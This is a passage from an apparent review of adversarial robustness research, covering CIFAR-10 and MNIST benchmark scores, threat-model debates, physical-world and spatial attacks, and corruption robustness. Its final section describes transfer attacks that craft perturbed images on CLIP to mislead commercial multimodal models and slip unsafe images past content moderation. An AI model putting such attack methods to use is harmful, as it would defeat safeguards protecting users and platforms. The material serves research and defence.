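Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% for another addition to this network, compared with 74.1% for the network alone in the same test. The addition labels an image by its distance to a typical point for each class. Wang found that ordinary gradient attacks fail on this design for superficial reasons, and rightly wrote a new attack to get around the problem, but nobody else appears to have attacked the defence yet. The defence also calculates part of each typical point from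 the other images in the same batch, so an image's label can depend on those images. Until someone tests the defence independently, 73.71% is the safer figure.

### What one can compare it with

Robustness still reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with the best undefended CIFAR-10 model, which classifies 99.50% of the unaltered test images correctly. The ten most robust models average 93.65%. The leading model makes 632 errors on the 10,000 images, compared with 50 for the best undefended model. Some of the gap comes from weaker architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

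The rise from 44.04% to 73.71% is a fair measure of progress since 2017, because the dataset, the perturbation size and the attack suite are the same. Most results from before 2017 can't be fairly compared with these. For example, the 87.15% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 comes from a one-step attack with an ε that does not convert to 8/255.

The result of Bastani and colleagues is even more misleading, probably because their attack was weak. At 20/255, it left 38.5% of labels unchanged on an undefended network, compared with the leaderboard's 0.0% at 8/255.

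The Carlini–Wagner distances agree better with today's scores. In 2016 the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack needed an average change of 0.013 to reach a random wrong label on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and 0.023 on a distilled one. Both are below today's limit of 0.031, so neither network would have scored well under it, although an exact score can't be calculated from an average distance.

One early MNIST result can still be compared with a later one. The adversarially trained maxout network of 2014 misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, while Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified only 4.4% at the larger limit of ε = 0.3. Even the longest PGD search raised its error rate to only 10.7%, so gradient masking alone cannot explain the improvement.

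### Whether the attacked images keep their labels

A robust accuracy of 100% is a sensible goal only if the correct label survives every permitted perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues had reason to doubt this. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of many sizes and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. In their fit, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. With perfectly realistic images and unlimited computing power, the formula predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of 2024.

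The researchers examined the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled each image. An image counted as valid if at least two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a picture of a different object. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

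If people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%, close to where the formula flattens out. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This is good evidence that 8/255 is large enough to change what some photographs show, but the exact ceiling is much less certain. The raters were a few members of the team, and they judged only images the model got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images it got right may be invalid too, and removing those would lower the model's corrected score. The photographs they judged were also harder than average even before the attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked copies than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they got about 11% of the originals wrong, so nearly a third of their errors on the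 attacked copies would have occurred without any attack.

Which images are invalid also depends on the model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite ImageNet experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which perturbations misled people more often if the attacked network was robust. A weaker network might fail on perturbations that leave the object clear, so one cannot subtract 727 images from every model's test.

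A classifier could in principle score above the human level of 90%, because the benchmark would count the label "horse" as correct even for an altered photograph in which people now see a dog. A score well above 90% would therefore be a reason to suspect that a model's labels stay the same when they should change.

MNIST may already have reached that point. With image changes limited to an L∞ distance of 0.3, Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in 21% of cases. A classifier that always agreed with people could score at most about 79%, yet the 2017 network scored 89.3%. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples. A network with learned thresholds could also ignore a faint stroke that a person can read, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising digits.

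### The case for and against continued use

Researchers still use CIFAR-10 at 8/255, partly because it takes little compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies fast adversarial training, in which a network can suddenly lose its robustness partway through. Its method reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack with an 18-layer residual network. This network is small enough that the researchers could repeat the training four times and report that the score varied by about 0.2 points, which few groups could do with a network trained on 500 million samples.

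Because the setting is fixed, researchers can also compare a new defence with dozens of earlier ones without rerunning them. The problem is still far from solved, as the best model fails on more than a quarter of the test images, or about a fifth if one accepts the corrected count. Bartoldson and colleagues find this worrying because the task is so simple. They argue that if nobody can make a classifier robust on ten classes of tiny photographs, doing so for much larger general-purpose models may be impractical.

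That inference is questionable because part of the difficulty comes from the benchmark itself. Researchers have now compared nearly a hundred models on the same 10,000 test images, using one distance measure and one perturbation size. A score near 74% has a standard error of about 0.4 points from the choice of test images alone, so small differences between leading entries are weak evidence of which would do better on new photographs. The gains since 2020 have also come largely from bigger networks and more synthetic data. If other datasets lack equally good image generators, these gains are better evidence of progress on CIFAR-10 than of progress in robustness generally.

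The networks on the leaderboard also differ from the models that most people now train. It is common to take a large network already trained on millions of other images and fine-tune it for the task. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested a transformer trained this way. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it classified 97.88% of unaltered images correctly, but none under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under FGSM was 44.01%, so the one-step test of 2014 would badly overestimate the robustness of a recent model too.

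Some researchers have moved to larger photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, uses robust ImageNet classifiers tested with perturbations of 4/255. This is half the perturbation size used on CIFAR-10, so the scores are not comparable.

CIFAR-10 is now a more useful robustness benchmark than MNIST. A defence that fails on MNIST at an L∞ distance of 0.3 is not worth testing further, but one that succeeds may only have learned to round pixels. CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut, and AutoAttack at 8/255 still exposes defences that do not work. High accuracy under that attack is evidence of robustness to small L∞ changes on CIFAR-10 images, and claims about other distances or datasets need separate tests.

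## What small-perturbation scores say about real-world robustness

In a test of robust accuracy at 8/255, the attacker starts with an image from the test set, edits its pixel values directly, changes none of them by more than 8/255 and, if the test is white-box, knows the model's parameters. Each of these conditions fits some uses of image classifiers better than others.

| Rule | Where it holds | Where it fails |
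|---|---|---|
| The attacker starts from a given image | Someone wants one particular photograph to pass a filter | A spammer can draw a new image from scratch |
| The attacker edits pixel values | A website accepts uploaded files | A car or phone takes its own picture |
| The change stays within a small distance | Rarely a strict requirement, though a subtle change may escape notice for longer | Pirates and vandals can make obvious changes |
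| The attacker knows the parameters | The developer has published the model | A company runs the model on its own servers |

The last rule matters less than it seems because an attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute model, as the attacks on hosted MNIST classifiers showed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also defends the rule, arguing that designers cannot count on keeping a defence secret.

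### The argument that few attackers are so limited

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked at more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations and asked which real attackers would accept those limits. The attackers they could think of had other constraints:

- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the video. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with cropping or a large border.
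- A person banned from a building has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards. Any disguise will do if it looks like a real face.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, and a malware author has to deliver a working program. Both can change everything else.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything at all.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) found no compelling case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. The usual example was a stop sign with tiny changes that a self-driving car misreads. But a vandal could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars must handle missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

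Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed the background pixels without limit, leaving each digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically took six tries to cause an error. Such changes can leave a digit easy for a person to read, but they far exceed the 0.3 limit.

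The paper's most pointed objection is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on unmodified images, which makes this attack easier. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and FGSM finds errors of this kind. The test set attack is also useless to someone who needs one particular image to be misclassified.

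### The reply

Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues concede that limits on pixel distance are a poor match for real threats, but they defend tests based on those limits as a minimal condition for robustness. The tests are precisely defined, so researchers can disprove a claim of robustness, and a model that fails them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

A model's accuracy against a realistic attacker cannot be higher than its accuracy against small perturbations alone if the attacker can also make those perturbations. For example, a pirate who can crop a video can also change each pixel slightly. The argument is weaker for an attacker who can reach the model only through a camera, because printing and photographing an image may destroy a small perturbation.

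Carlini and colleagues give two further reasons for adversarial testing that do not depend on a human attacker. It compares models with people, who resist adversarial changes far better, and it can expose rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

Small-perturbation tests are less useful for predicting which defences will work elsewhere. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the 2014 FGSM paper treated small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that solutions to it would generalise. They say the best solutions so far have essentially optimised the score and do not seem to generalise.

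### Printed and photographed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether small perturbations survive a camera. They attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and then followed these steps:

1. Print the original and adversarial images on an office printer.
2. Photograph the pages by hand with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead.
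3. Crop the images automatically, using square barcodes in the corners of each page.
4. Classify the cropped photographs with the same network.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" measured a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. The results below are for randomly chosen images and ε = 16 out of 255.

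| Attack | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on photos of them | Accuracy on photos of the originals | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated FGSM steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on the image files worked worst after the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps depend on subtler patterns, which the printer and camera destroy more easily. Each test used 102 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The differences in destruction rate are much larger than that.

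Smaller perturbations reduced accuracy less. With FGSM at ε = 2, the network correctly classified 54.5% of the photos of adversarial images, compared with 65.7% of the photos of the originals. An attacker who can choose the picture does much better. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images on which FGSM at ε = 16 had already caused a confident error, accuracy on the photos fell to 5.1%. For the least-likely-class attack, the same selection instead raised accuracy from 60.0% to 87.5%.

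These attacks did not account for the camera, so a more specialised attack could do better. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes one that computes its loss from the model's predictions on photographs of the printouts. It reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, while ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations were no longer effective after printing. The FGSM failure conflicts with the 2016 result, but the newer test used only six images. Both experiments used flat printouts, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that the 2016 attack was tested under only small variations in light, distance and angle.

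*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the commercial sign-recognition systems in production cars. Some attacks succeeded every time against particular functions, but overall success rates were much lower than the academic results had suggested. This is probably because many commercial systems store signs they have already detected, so briefly fooling the classifier may not be enough.

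*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving cars from two leading brands past adversarial signs, ten times per scenario. A false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing warning appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. The researchers tested on one sunny afternoon and scored what the car displayed rather than the size of any perturbation. The result shows that attacks on deployed systems can work, but it does not show that the small perturbations used in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests would work on those systems.

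### Rotations and shifts

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of some changes to a photograph. Shifting an image by one pixel is hardly noticeable, yet it can change many pixel values by a lot. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. To measure the worst case, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted an error if the network misclassified any of them.

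| Network | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% |
| MNIST, trained on rotations and shifts | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% |
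| CIFAR-10, trained on rotations and shifts | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |

Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against shifts and rotations on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST network less robust. Most of the harm on MNIST came from shifts. With shifts alone, the adversarially trained network had a worst-case accuracy of 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary one. With rotations alone, the two networks were about equally accurate.

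The networks in the third and sixth rows were trained on the hardest of ten random rotations and shifts of each training image, and they did far better. The weakness can therefore be avoided, but only if training includes the kind of change used in the test.

Measuring robustness to rotations and shifts also requires its own attack. A gradient search over angles and shifts left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.69% accuracy, while trying all 775 combinations left it with 2.80%. Even ten random tries reduced accuracy to 20.13%. The loss has many separate peaks as the image turns and moves, and the gradient search gets stuck on low ones. Someone who knows nothing about the model can therefore find these errors more easily by trying random angles and shifts than an expert can by using gradients.

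### Blur, fog and other common corruptions

Most image damage is not caused by an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built test sets for such damage and explicitly distinguished them from worst-case tests. The CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as fog, and digital changes such as lower contrast.

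Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against image corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on corrupted versions of both ImageNet and MNIST, especially with fog and low contrast. Other studies had reported gains on CIFAR-10-C, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found a benefit from adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed.

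The perturbation size used in training explains part of the disagreement. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained the same 18-layer residual network in several ways and measured each version's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 1/255 | 82.7% |
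| Adversarial, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 73.8% |
| Adversarial, L2, best size found | 83.4% |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation size ε of 1/255 raised accuracy on corrupted images by about 8 percentage points, but training at 8/255, the size used on the leaderboard, did not raise it. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger ε lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. Earlier studies had often tested published robust models without adjusting ε. Even the best adversarial training lowered accuracy on images with fog or low contrast, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point.

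Adding plain noise to half the training images worked slightly better than any of these adversarial methods. The comparison favours noise, because Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 corruptions. It still shows that a method can be one of the better choices for images nobody has attacked even if it does very little against FGSM, as noise did in the 2014 maxout experiments.

### Worst-case and average-case error

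Suppose a network reads 10,000 handwritten digits a day. It misreads 1% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits that an attacker has altered. If nobody attacks it, it makes 100 errors a day. If 10 of the digits come from an attacker, it makes about 110, and if 1,000 do, it makes 1,080. The expected error rate is

$$E(q) = (1-q)\,e_{\text{clean}} + q\,e_{\text{adv}}$$

where $q$ is the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An adversarial error rate describes only the case $q = 1$. A network with a terrible adversarial score can therefore be the better choice where attacks are rare.

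One can compute the share of attacks at which a defence starts to pay off. The leading CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images and 26.29% of attacked ones. The most accurate undefended model misclassifies 0.50% of unaltered images. If it fails on every attacked one, the two have equal expected error at

$$q = \frac{6.32 - 0.50}{(100 - 0.50) - (26.29 - 6.32)} = 7.3\%$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for adversarial logit pairing, which is better than an undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. Attackers later bypassed this defence, so the real threshold is probably higher. A third model, trained with PGD, resisted attacks better than the undefended model but was never the best of the three, however often attackers were present.

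These calculations assume that all errors are equally harmful and that $q$ stays fixed. Neither assumption is likely to hold where someone profits from an error. An attacker picks the cheque or banned photograph whose misclassification is worth the most, and more attackers appear once an attack is known to work. The average is therefore a better guide for sorting holiday photographs than for blocking illegal content.

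Average-case and worst-case errors are also connected. If the decision boundary near a CIFAR-10 image is flat and Gaussian noise causes an error 1% of the time, an adversarial perturbation about 24 times shorter than the noise can also cause an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) develops this connection and shows through measurements on CIFAR-10 that errors under noise occur around most test images, not just a few difficult ones, even for networks trained on noise.

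### Attacks on current multimodal models

Many recent attacks target multimodal models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The attacker usually has no access to the model's parameters, so they develop the attack on CLIP, a family of openly available models that match images with captions, and rely on it transferring. They change a source image within an L∞ limit until CLIP represents it much like a chosen target image, then send the result to the commercial model they are attacking. The attack succeeds if that model describes the target image instead of the source.

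Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial models this way in *One Attack to Fool Them All*. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. They built the images without querying those models. Letting a model reason for longer was not a reliable defence and sometimes made the attack more effective. The attack also got unsafe images past content moderation, where a real attacker can edit pixels and starts from a given picture.

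Success rates depend heavily on the attack and on what counts as success. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claimed a success rate above 90% for an attack called M-Attack on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Nie and colleagues measured a rate of 29.1% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4. Newer models may be harder to fool with M-Attack, but Nie and colleagues' own attack shows that the low rate doesn't mean GPT-5.4 is robust.

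The scoring method matters just as much. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) scores an attack by how similar the model's caption is to the target. M-Attack's average success on four commercial and open models was 50% at a similarity threshold of 0.3, 22% at 0.7 and 11% at 0.8. On GPT-5 mini, its success fell from 24% to 1%. Most of these attacks therefore moved the caption towards the target without making it a close match.

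The same attack also succeeds at different rates on different models. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attack that alters both the image and its caption succeeded 69% of the time on the two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates on small open models from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to above 45% on Granite-Vision.

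No study appears to have tested whether the ranking of defences on CIFAR-10 predicts their ranking in multimodal models, but there is some evidence on whether robustness from adversarial training carries over. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected existing adversarially trained image networks to a language model. Networks with large-scale adversarial training on images and captions kept much of their robustness. They raised accuracy on questions about attacked images by an average of 11.7% compared with earlier robust versions of CLIP. Networks trained adversarially only on ImageNet were robust as classifiers but kept much less of that robustness when connected to the language model.

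The min–max training that researchers developed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 still works, but its results depend on the network it starts from. When Malik and colleagues applied it directly to a multimodal model with an ordinary image network, the model became worse on both unattacked and attacked images. When they started from a robust image network, the same training raised the score on attacked questions by another 4.3%.

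They also report that randomly changing the image before classification protected ordinary models about as well as robust training did. In that test, the attacker knew the model's parameters but didn't know about the random changes. Gu and Rigazio found in 2014 that their autoencoder seemed to work just as well until they attacked it together with the classifier.
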